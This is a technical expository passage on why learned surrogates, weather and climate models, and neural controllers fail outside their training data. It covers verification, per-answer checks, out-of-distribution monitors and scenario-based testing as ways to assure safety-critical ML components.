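In materials science, researchers have traced one common error to the way they collect training data. A universal interatomic potential aims to cover nearly every element and compound. Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested three of them, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. These potentials had learned mostly from calculations in which a crystal settles into its lowest-energy arrangement, so the training data contain mainly small forces on atoms near their resting positions. The tests put atoms in less comfortable places:

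| Quantity | Cases | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of a surface | 147 surfaces | nearly all too low |
| Energy of a missing, extra or misplaced atom | about 130 defects | mostly too low |
| Highest vibration frequency | 229 materials | too low for over 90 percent |
| Energy barrier to a moving magnesium ion | 470 paths | mostly too low, by 0.30 to 0.49 eV on average for the three models |
| Forces in a crystal at 1,000 kelvin | 1,000 compounds | too weak for over 90 percent |

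Deng and colleagues call this pattern softening because the predicted energy rises too little as atoms leave their resting positions, as if the bonds were weak springs. Vibration frequencies vary with the square root of the stiffness, so if every force is 80 percent of its proper size, the frequencies come out about 11 percent too low.

An error in a predicted energy barrier can greatly change the predicted reaction rate. Ions hop over a barrier E at a rate roughly proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a barrier that is 0.30 eV too low makes hops about 110,000 times too frequent, so a battery material could look far more conductive than it is. The mistake would barely change an error averaged over the ion's motion, because with a true barrier of 0.5 eV, an ion spends only about four billionths as much time near the top as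 near the bottom.

Softening is unusually easy to correct because the errors have the same sign and nearly the same relative size. If one new quantum-mechanical calculation shows that the predicted forces are 80 percent of the true ones, multiplying the predictions by 1.25 removes much of the error in that material. Deng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single additional example also worked. *Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports that fine-tuning improved accuracy outside the original training data in case studies that include battery electrolytes and defects in metals.

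Fine-tuning does not make a potential reliable everywhere. Hänseroth and Dreßler describe a fine-tuned potential whose simulations broke down. The new examples may also inherit the universal potential's bias, because developers often choose them from a simulation run with that potential, and a simulation with a soft potential reaches the wrong arrangements of atoms. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines this problem in liquids. It compares collecting examples with the universal potential throughout to collecting them with a potential that the researchers fine-tune again after each round.

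### When a test of new materials is really interpolation

Materials researchers often test generalisation by withholding a whole category of materials from training. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) withheld single elements, rows and columns of the periodic table, and types of crystal structure. They concluded that many such tests only require interpolation, because the withheld materials lie among materials that remain in the training data.

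The chlorides of sodium, potassium and rubidium show how this can happen. Sodium chloride and rubidium chloride both consist of repeating cubes, with edges of 5.64 and 6.59 ångströms. A straight line through these two values, plotted against the size of the metal ion, predicts 6.32 for potassium chloride, and the true value is 6.29. Potassium is not in the model's data, but its ion is between sodium's and rubidium's in size.

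The same line works for lithium chloride, which lies outside the range of the two training points. It predicts 5.15 ångströms, and the true value is about 5.13. The extrapolation succeeds because the edge length depends almost linearly on ion size while the arrangement of the atoms stays the same. For caesium chloride, the line predicts about 6.9 ångströms, but the repeating cube normally has an edge of only 4.12 ångströms because the atoms are arranged differently. This change in arrangement can't be predicted from the data for the first two salts.

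Whether an input counts as out-of-distribution therefore depends on how we describe it. Potassium is new as an element but not in its ion size. Deng and colleagues' tests, by contrast, exposed serious errors without needing a new element. The potentials had been trained on elements from across the periodic table, but on few examples of atoms at a surface or halfway between two resting positions. A good score on a withheld element is thus little evidence that a potential can simulate a fracture.

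### Changed equations, boundaries and run lengths

Surrogates for differential equations allow a more exact analysis, since we know the equation and can calculate what a change should do. Suppose a surrogate for heat flow along a rod updates the temperature uᵢ at each grid point by

new uᵢ = uᵢ + r·(uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁), where r = κ·Δt/Δx².

Here κ measures how readily heat spreads through the material, Δt is the time step and Δx is the grid spacing. The surrogate learns r = 0.2 from simulations of one insulated rod, and it receives neither κ nor Δx as an input. Its training error is zero. Three changes then spoil it:

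- Coefficient: if κ doubles, r should be 0.4, and the surrogate spreads heat at half the true speed.
- Resolution: if Δx halves, r should be 0.8, and the surrogate spreads heat at a quarter of the true speed.
- Boundary: if someone holds the ends of the rod at 0 °C, the rod should cool to 0 °C, but the surrogate conserves all its heat.

A hand-written solver contains the formula for r, so it adjusts to the first two changes. Numerical analysts have proved that this scheme is unstable when r exceeds 0.5, so they would know to shorten the time step before using the finer grid. Developers could give the surrogate κ and Δx as inputs, but it would learn their effect only if the training simulations varied them.

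*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) describes a realistic test of changed boundary conditions, in which researchers ran a learned ocean model under the surface conditions of 6,000 years ago. They chose this period because its surface conditions differ from the training data mainly in their pattern, while most individual values stay close to the training range. The model reproduced the large-scale climate, the seasons and the ocean's variability, but did less well on interactions deep in the ocean. Lowering the mean squared error during training did not reliably improve these results.

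A neural network can fail on states missing from its training data even when the underlying equations stay the same. Messori and colleagues recall a 2019 experiment by Scher and Messori with the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that give a highly simplified description of convection. Its solutions keep returning to a butterfly-shaped set of states. A network trained on the whole set reproduced it almost perfectly, but a network trained without part of the set did very poorly on that part. The system has only three variables and the data contain no measurement noise, so neither high dimension nor bad data can explain the failure.

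Errors also compound over long runs, so a fault too small to notice in one step can eventually dominate the solution. Suppose the true solution contains a faint ripple with an amplitude of 0.001 that shrinks by 1 percent per step, but the surrogate makes it grow by 1 percent. The error after one step is 0.00002. After 1,000 steps, the true ripple has almost vanished, while the surrogate's has an amplitude of 21. Training on single-step squared error barely penalizes this fault.

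Real models show both growth and decay. Sun and colleagues had to add random noise to FourCastNet's inputs during training to keep their ensemble forecasts stable. Tsao and colleagues extended NowcastNet's rain forecasts from three hours to 24 by feeding its outputs back in as inputs, but the rain bands drifted and faded after about six hours. StormGen's storms stayed coherent for the full 24 hours, probably because it generates all the hours together without using its own output as the next input. It was also given the storm's intended duration and severity, which NowcastNet was not.

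### Learned physics in a warmer climate

Learned replacements for a climate model's small-scale physics can work well in the present climate. Messori and colleagues mention a neural network in the Korean weather model that ran up to 2,000 times faster than the radiation code it replaced, without making forecasts of rain or temperature significantly worse.

Neural networks that model clouds can fail when the climate warms, as Beucler and colleagues' network did without climate-invariant inputs. The risk should be greatest in the tropics, because the training data contain no examples of air from a warmer region. When a cooler region warms, its air becomes more like air from closer to the equator, which is already in the training data.

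Running a learned model for several steps can reveal another kind of failure. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) examines the storm that damaged California's Oroville Dam in 2017. The researchers simulated the storm in past, present and future climates with a physics-based model, then ran neural weather models from the corresponding starting conditions. Two networks based on Fourier neural operators lost almost all of the difference between the future and present storms within 24 hours. Even for the smaller change from past to present climate, the neural models showed a weaker difference than the physics-based model later in the storm. Like FourCastNet with the strong cyclones, the two networks seem to have moved an unfamiliar state back towards the weather in their training data.

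Other evidence is more favourable for short forecasts. Sun and colleagues cite work by Rackow and others in which the skill of neural weather models remained fairly robust under climate change. The starting state of a forecast for the next day or so can already include much of the warming, but a climate projection has to calculate how the atmosphere responds to added greenhouse gases over decades. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes producing physically consistent responses to unobserved conditions as a central open challenge. It also notes that AI weather models still depend on physics-based models for training data and starting conditions.

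Fast learned models are attractive for estimating very rare events because they can generate thousands of simulated years. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) uses them for this purpose, but cautions that a model trained on one period may not generalise to conditions missing from that period. Simulating more years reduces the random error in an estimate but does not correct a model's wrong response to warming.

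One way around the problem is to train on physics-based simulations of the future instead of past weather. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) compares a learned imitation of a climate model with the original for 2080 to 2100 under moderate emissions. The extremes agreed well for all variables, except that the highest humidity and wind values were slightly low. These were monthly averages, which are easier to match than a single afternoon's heat. The climate model also has its own errors, so agreement with it does not show that the projection is right.

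### What the experiments mean for PAC guarantees

None of these failures contradicts a PAC theorem, because the tests did not meet its i.i.d. assumption. The cyclone experiment deliberately broke that assumption by removing strong cyclones from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe it as a question about out-of-distribution generalisation. The assumption would fail even with those cyclones included, because weather snapshots six hours apart are far from independent.

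The experiment fits the three-term bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues well. On the yes-or-no question of whether the pressure in a storm will fall below 970 hPa, the networks trained on the full data did fairly well for strong cyclones, and they forecast ordinary weather as accurately as the others. FourCastNet's hypothesis class therefore contains functions that can handle both, so λ, the lowest combined error, is not the main problem. But networks trained with and without strong cyclones perform alike on ordinary weather and disagree on most Category 5 storms. Such a pair makes the divergence d large, so the bound allows the failure that occurred.

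Each success had a specific advantage beyond a small average error. The training data included storms similar to the Dubai storm elsewhere, and the potassium ion is between its neighbours in size. Lithium chloride follows a law that stays nearly linear beyond the data. Softening has such a simple form that one calculation outside the old training data can largely correct it. In each case, the evidence that the model will work comes from knowledge of storms, salts or bonds, which does not affect a PAC guarantee for the training distribution.

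Researchers could get a valid guarantee by testing on the events that matter, but those events are rare. If a model correctly forecast all 20 Category 5 cyclones, the earlier formula for tests without failures would give a miss rate of at most 15 percent at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 independent cyclones, or some 900 years at the pace of 2018 to 2023.

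## Other ways to show that a learned component is safe

Engineers can gather some evidence about a learned component without waiting for rare events. A trained network is a fixed formula, so they can analyse it like any other. They can also check its answers one at a time, or restrict the inputs it receives. Each method relies on its own assumptions, but these are often easier to examine than the claim that future inputs will follow the training distribution.

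### Proving a property over a region

Formal verification checks whether a neural network has a given property, such as an output that stays below 0.1 for every input in a stated range. A verifier proves the property, finds an input that violates it (a counterexample), or runs out of time. A proof covers every input in the range, however rare.

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x + 0.5), and the output y = a − b. To prove that y never exceeds 0.1, a verifier can proceed as follows:

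1. Interval bounds: a lies between 0 and 1, and b between 0 and 1.5, so y is at most 1. This is too weak, because it combines the largest a with the smallest b, which cannot occur at the same x.
2. Linear bounds: throughout the range, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at least (x + 0.5)/2. Subtracting them cancels x and gives y ≤ 0.25.
3. Branching: split the range at x = 0. On the left, a is zero and b is never negative, so y ≤ 0. On the right, both neurons are active and y = x − (x + 0.5) = −0.5. The property therefore holds.

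Steps 1 and 2 are forms of bound propagation, which a verifier repeats layer by layer in a larger network. Branch-and-bound means splitting the problem whenever the bounds are too loose. If n neurons can be either active or inactive within the range, there are up to 2ⁿ cases, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. In practice, good bounds often settle most of the cases at once.

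A verifier can find a narrow bump in the network even if the bump lies between all the samples, but it cannot find one in the target function because it has no access to that function. Engineers therefore have to state a property that the correct function is known to satisfy.

### ACAS Xu

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is the standard test case for verifiers. Its tables score five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), the tables for horizontal manoeuvres alone take up several gigabytes, which is a serious obstacle on small unmanned aircraft.

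*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how researchers divided the score table into parts and trained a small network on each. In simulated encounters, the networks performed as well as the table. But simulations cover only a sample of the possible encounters, and a network can give wrong scores between the table's entries.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for linear inequalities combined with ReLU functions and tested it on 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks. Researchers now check four of the ten properties its developers wrote on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. Some of the original runs took days, and some never finished.

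Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools decided all 186 queries within a limit of about two minutes per query. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

Most of the failures are less alarming than they sound. In 39 of them, the intruder is far away and much slower, and the network gives "clear of conflict" the worst of the five scores, so it advises an unnecessary turn. Two other properties forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and the distance is shrinking, and both fail on the same three networks. These networks handle encounters in which the aircraft are at least a minute from losing vertical separation, so advising no turn may be reasonable. The original study excluded them when checking these two properties.

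Even 186 proofs would not have shown that the system prevents collisions, because each property concerns a single piece of advice and a collision results from a sequence of them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed whole encounters under the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which cells could lead to one. Where they could not prove safety, they made the cells smaller, until they found encounters in which the original networks steered the aircraft into a collision.

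Binary decision diagrams are another way to shrink the tables, besides the prototype's networks. A diagram looks up an answer by testing one bit of the input at a time, and it stores repeated parts of the table only once. It can reproduce a table exactly, which would leave no learning error to verify. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* compares diagrams with networks and the original tables on embedded hardware.

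### How far verifiers reach

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Its results varied between groups of queries:

| Task | Weights in the network | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
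| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Generator settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small pictures in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small pictures, vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large pictures (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its queries, some of which involved changing only a single pixel. The vision transformers are much smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound.

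These proofs often cover only very small regions. One set of queries tests whether an indoor camera still recognises an object after moving by up to a hundredth of a millimetre, and such a proof does not cover a movement of a centimetre. The National Academies judged in 2025 that verification was orders of magnitude behind the best perception models, and that scaling it up to give foundation models meaningful safety guarantees was not feasible. Nobody has a formula for "there is a car in this picture" either, so engineers cannot write down the most important property of a perception component.

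Surrogates with a few named inputs are much better suited to verification. The properties to check often come from physics. For example, a pressure must rise with temperature, or a predicted part life must fall as wear increases. Checking such a property can also reveal a fault that a small average error hides. The competition's extended track included 50 queries on whether ACAS Xu networks respond monotonically, and the leading tools found a counterexample to every one.

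Verifiers can have bugs. The verifier NeuralSAT received 94 penalties for wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples. The winner received one, on a benchmark that its own team had designed to catch such errors by hiding counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received none, although a team at Stony Brook University had written it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

A false proof can easily go unnoticed, because the organisers penalise one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had already removed the cases in which a thorough search found a counterexample, so the competition results don't show whether ACT's lead reflects a major advance or a bug. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

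### From the proof to the processor

Most verifiers prove properties of a network in exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Different graphics processors and software libraries use different orders, and some vary the order from run to run.

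Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. They gave a digit-recognition network an extra neuron that sums 512 small numbers that total 2, then adds a huge number and subtracts it. In that order, the result is 2. If the processor adds the huge number first, the small numbers are lost and the result is 0, which activates a hidden part of the network that changes its answers. With one software library on a graphics processor, accuracy fell from 98.11 to 0.11 percent. In most of the other set-ups they tried, the network worked normally.

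Four of the eight verifiers tested missed this sabotage. All eight missed another version, which reacts to a change between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. These verifiers had computed correct bounds for the network in exact arithmetic, but the computer evaluated a different function.

An ordinary network contains no such trap, and its rounding errors are usually small enough for a safety margin to cover. In the two-neuron example, the largest exact output is 0 and the limit is 0.1, so the property holds for any rounding error below 0.1. If the limit were 0, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ could break the property. Engineers still have to prove a bound on the rounding error of the real code, as numerical routines have always required.

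Fixing the hardware, precision and order of operations makes this easier. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is valid for the deployed network if both use the same order of operations and rounding rules. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has a bounded rounding error.

Quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits, causes larger changes. Rounding a network's weights to eight bits produces a different function, and a proof for the original does not apply to it without a bound on the difference. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks II* (2021), the second joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, therefore distinguishes the trained model from the inference model that runs on board. In its development process, developers verify the inference model separately after converting it for the target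 hardware.

### Checking each answer

For many numerical problems, checking an answer is much faster than finding one. A program can then verify every output of a learned component as it arrives, so nobody needs to know in advance which inputs will occur.

Kepler's equation, which astronomers use to locate a planet in its orbit, is a simple example. For an orbit with eccentricity 0.5, it is

E − 0.5·sin E = M,

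where M is known from the time and E is the unknown angle. Suppose a network proposes the answer Ê. Substituting Ê into the equation leaves a residual r = Ê − 0.5·sin Ê − M. The slope of the left-hand side is never below 0.5, so

|Ê − E| ≤ 2·|r|.

If the residual is 0.001, the angle is wrong by at most 0.002. This bounds the error for the particular input, which a PAC guarantee does not do, and requires one evaluation of the sine.

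The factor of 2 comes from the equation, and it can be much larger in other problems. For a system of linear equations with a symmetric positive-definite matrix, the factor is 1 divided by the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is 10⁻⁶, a residual of 0.0001 allows an error of up to 100. The physics-informed networks in the earlier examples had the same weakness.

A program can also use the network's answer as a starting point. Rewriting Kepler's equation as E = M + 0.5·sin E gives a rule that at least halves the error each time the program applies it. To reach an accuracy of 10⁻⁵, a guess that is wrong by 0.01 needs at most 10 steps, and a guess that is wrong by 3 needs at most 19. The convergence proof covers every starting point, so a bad guess slows the program but does not make the result wrong.

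With some other solvers, the result depends on the starting guess. Newton's method can diverge from a bad one, and if an equation has several solutions, different guesses may lead to different solutions. For instance, a compressed beam can buckle to the left or to the right, and both shapes satisfy the equations. In a real-time system, the solver must also finish on time from the worst guess the network can make. If 19 steps are too many, the speed-up from typical guesses doesn't help.

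Partial checks can still catch serious errors. Power grid operators want the cheapest generator settings that meet demand, and surrogates can predict these much faster than an optimiser can compute them. A short program can check whether the predicted settings balance supply and demand at every node and stay within the limits on lines, generators and voltages. Settings that pass are feasible but may not be the cheapest. Checking conservation laws is a weaker test of this kind, as the example of learned cloud physics showed.

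There is no quick way to check the whole of a weather forecast or a medical image. In these cases, a proof over a region has the advantage that engineers complete it before deployment, whereas an output check needs a plan for handling answers that fail.

### Monitors and fallbacks

A monitor checks the input instead of the answer. If the input looks unfamiliar, the system switches to a fallback, such as the original solver, a simpler controller or a person.

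The simplest monitor for a surrogate checks that each input variable lies within the range of its training data. With 15 input variables this is not enough, because each value can be ordinary while the combination is unlike anything in the sample. More elaborate monitors therefore score how unfamiliar the whole input is, for example by its distance to the nearest training examples. The threshold for this score can be set using the same ranking argument as conformal prediction. If 999 normal inputs are set aside and the threshold is the 990th lowest of their scores, a new normal input triggers a false alarm at most 1 percent of the time.

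This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed detections. Whether a dangerous input gets a high score depends on what it looks like, and the normal examples do not contain that information. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that in several settings, no learner trained only on normal data can come close to the best detector in its class for every kind of unfamiliar input.

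Their result is easiest to see when normal and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose a working sensor gives readings spread evenly from 60 to 80 bar, and a broken one gives readings within just one of the twenty 1-bar bands in that range. Half of all readings come from a broken sensor. Someone who knew the band could reject every reading in it and be wrong only 2.5 percent of the time, when a good reading fell there. A learner trained only on good readings has no information about which band it is. If it rejects k of the 20 bands, it rejects k/20 of the good readings and, averaged over the possible bands, accepts 1 − k/20 of the bad ones. Its average error is therefore 50 percent for any k, and more good readings would not help.

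An engineer would solve this problem by looking at several readings in a row, since a stuck sensor barely varies. But that requires somebody to have thought of stuck sensors. Fang and colleagues also identified conditions under which detection is learnable, so the theorem does not rule out useful monitors. It rules out a general promise that a monitor will recognise whatever is new. (The abstaining learners described earlier avoid part of the difficulty because they receive a batch of deployment inputs.)

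The National Academies describe deep networks as "lazy" because the networks represent only features that help with the training task. If a new kind of object differs from the known ones in some other feature, the network may represent it as familiar, and a monitor that relies on that representation will miss it. Detecting whether a vehicle has left its operational design domain can itself require a learned component, such as one that recognises fog, which also makes mistakes. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, reports that recent vision models have greatly improved anomaly detection but states that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty.

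Some monitors avoid these difficulties because engineers decide in advance which inputs the component may handle. Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed such a design for ACAS Xu in 2021. It uses the networks in regions where formal analysis has shown that they agree acceptably with the original tables, and keeps the relevant parts of those tables for everywhere else. The monitor only has to check which region an input is in, which takes a few comparisons.

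A fallback can be slow, and it can start too late to help. If a simulation takes an hour and its surrogate takes a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent raises the average time per answer to about 37 seconds. With this fallback, the surrogate is about 100 times faster than the simulation instead of 3,600 times. In a vehicle, the fallback must also still be able to prevent an accident when it takes over. An emergency brake can't do this if the monitor reacts when the car is already too close to stop.

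Monitoring can also reveal dangers that designers overlooked. Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses, since both can expose a new kind of failure before anyone is hurt. Some near misses are hard to recognise. Suppose a car must stay two metres from pedestrians and does so only because one jumped out of the way. The car's record shows no violation, so detecting the near miss requires working out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

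### Designing the data for coverage

PAC theory takes the distribution of the inputs as given. Dietterich proposes that developers instead choose the data deliberately so that accuracy does not depend on the distribution. Developers would divide the operational design domain into scenarios, collect enough examples of each, and check how the trained model behaves between the examples.

A National Academies report recommends a similar process. Designers list scenarios, including bad weather and deliberate attacks, and set an accuracy target for each based on how much harm an error could do. A separate team specifies and collects the test data. The report suggests having several teams write the requirements independently, because disagreements between them are a sign that something is missing. It concludes that learned components currently fall short of safety-critical standards because their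 statistical assumptions discount rare events, and that these components need verified accuracy throughout the operational domain.

Testing each scenario separately removes one of the assumptions behind a PAC guarantee, that scenarios are as frequent in use as in testing. If the error rate is at most ε in every scenario, it is at most ε for any mixture of them, so leaks can become 300 times as frequent without invalidating the guarantee. Suppose there are 200 scenarios and the target is an error rate of at most one in a thousand in each, with 95 percent confidence for all of them together. By the union bound, each scenario needs about 8,300 independent tests without an error, or about 1.7 million in all.

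This approach still assumes that the catalogue of scenarios is complete and that the tests within each scenario are representative of it. A detector might find 99.9 percent of the leaks in a test made up mostly of sudden ruptures but miss most slow leaks. Splitting the scenario into sudden and slow leaks would fix this, but only if somebody suspects that the speed of the leak matters.

Dietterich's check on behaviour between examples addresses part of this problem. For two neighbouring training inputs x₁ and x₂ and a network h, it finds the largest value of

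|h(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − αh(x₁) − (1 − α)h(x₂)|

for α between 0 and 1. This is how far the network strays from a straight line between the two examples. Finding the maximum, as opposed to trying a few values of α, is a task for a formal verifier.

If the network in the earlier experiment by Berner and colleagues fitted its samples closely, the check would have detected its large errors, because the target stays close to a straight line between neighbouring samples. For a network with one input, the error between two samples is at most the sum of its error at the samples, the result of the check, and the largest amount by which the target can deviate from the line. This last amount has to come from knowledge of the target, such as a limit on its second derivative. A network that passes the check could still miss a sudden change in the physics.

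When a component has many inputs, checking only the straight lines between pairs of examples leaves most of the input space unchecked. Covering the space between 15-dimensional examples requires checking regions with 16 corners, and Dietterich warns that existing methods for this may not scale.

### Combining statistics with explicit regions

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that a learned component can be safe enough on its own. They expect formal verification to remain too slow for real perception networks, and they consider an absolute guarantee infeasible because the environment is uncertain. They therefore aim for a statistical guarantee that covers a network and its monitor together.

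Their monitor records the network's internal features for known examples, groups similar ones and draws a box around each group. Some boxes contain examples that the network got right, and others contain its mistakes. When a new input arrives, the monitor accepts the network's answer if the features fall in a good box and rejects it if they fall in a bad one. Bensalem and colleagues propose two estimates:

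- for each box, a PAC-type bound on how often the box's verdict is wrong for inputs that fall inside it;
- for all the boxes together, a bound on how often the monitor misjudges whether a future input belongs to a confirmed box.

They leave combining the two for future work. The boxes resemble Dietterich's scenarios, except that an algorithm finds the boxes in the network's features, whereas engineers name scenarios in advance. This makes the boxes easier to produce but harder to interpret, and two physically different situations can end up in the same box if the network represents them alike. The examples used for the bounds must also be different from those used to define the boxes.

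Bensalem and colleagues also ask how to use a component's error rate when analyzing the whole system. A single rate is enough if the component's failures are unrelated to those of other components. If failures tend to coincide, as when fog affects both a camera and a laser sensor, the analysis must use an error estimate for the particular input.

Their pessimism about verification now looks too strong for small networks, because verifiers have settled every ACAS Xu query. It still seems right for large perception systems, where some statistical estimate is therefore unavoidable.

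### Where averages are the right measure

All of these methods still use PAC-type estimates. Testing each scenario gives a PAC bound for a single fixed model, which works well for targets such as one error in a thousand. Developers can also estimate a monitor's false-alarm rate this way, because it is an average over normal operation, which they can sample easily.

Averages are most useful where errors only slow the program down. If a network supplies the starting point for a solver that always converges, the network's mistakes only add steps, and the operator of a computing centre cares about the average number of steps. The number of steps has a known maximum, so the loss is bounded as the theorems require. If the inputs change, the bound on the average may fail, but the program will only run more slowly.
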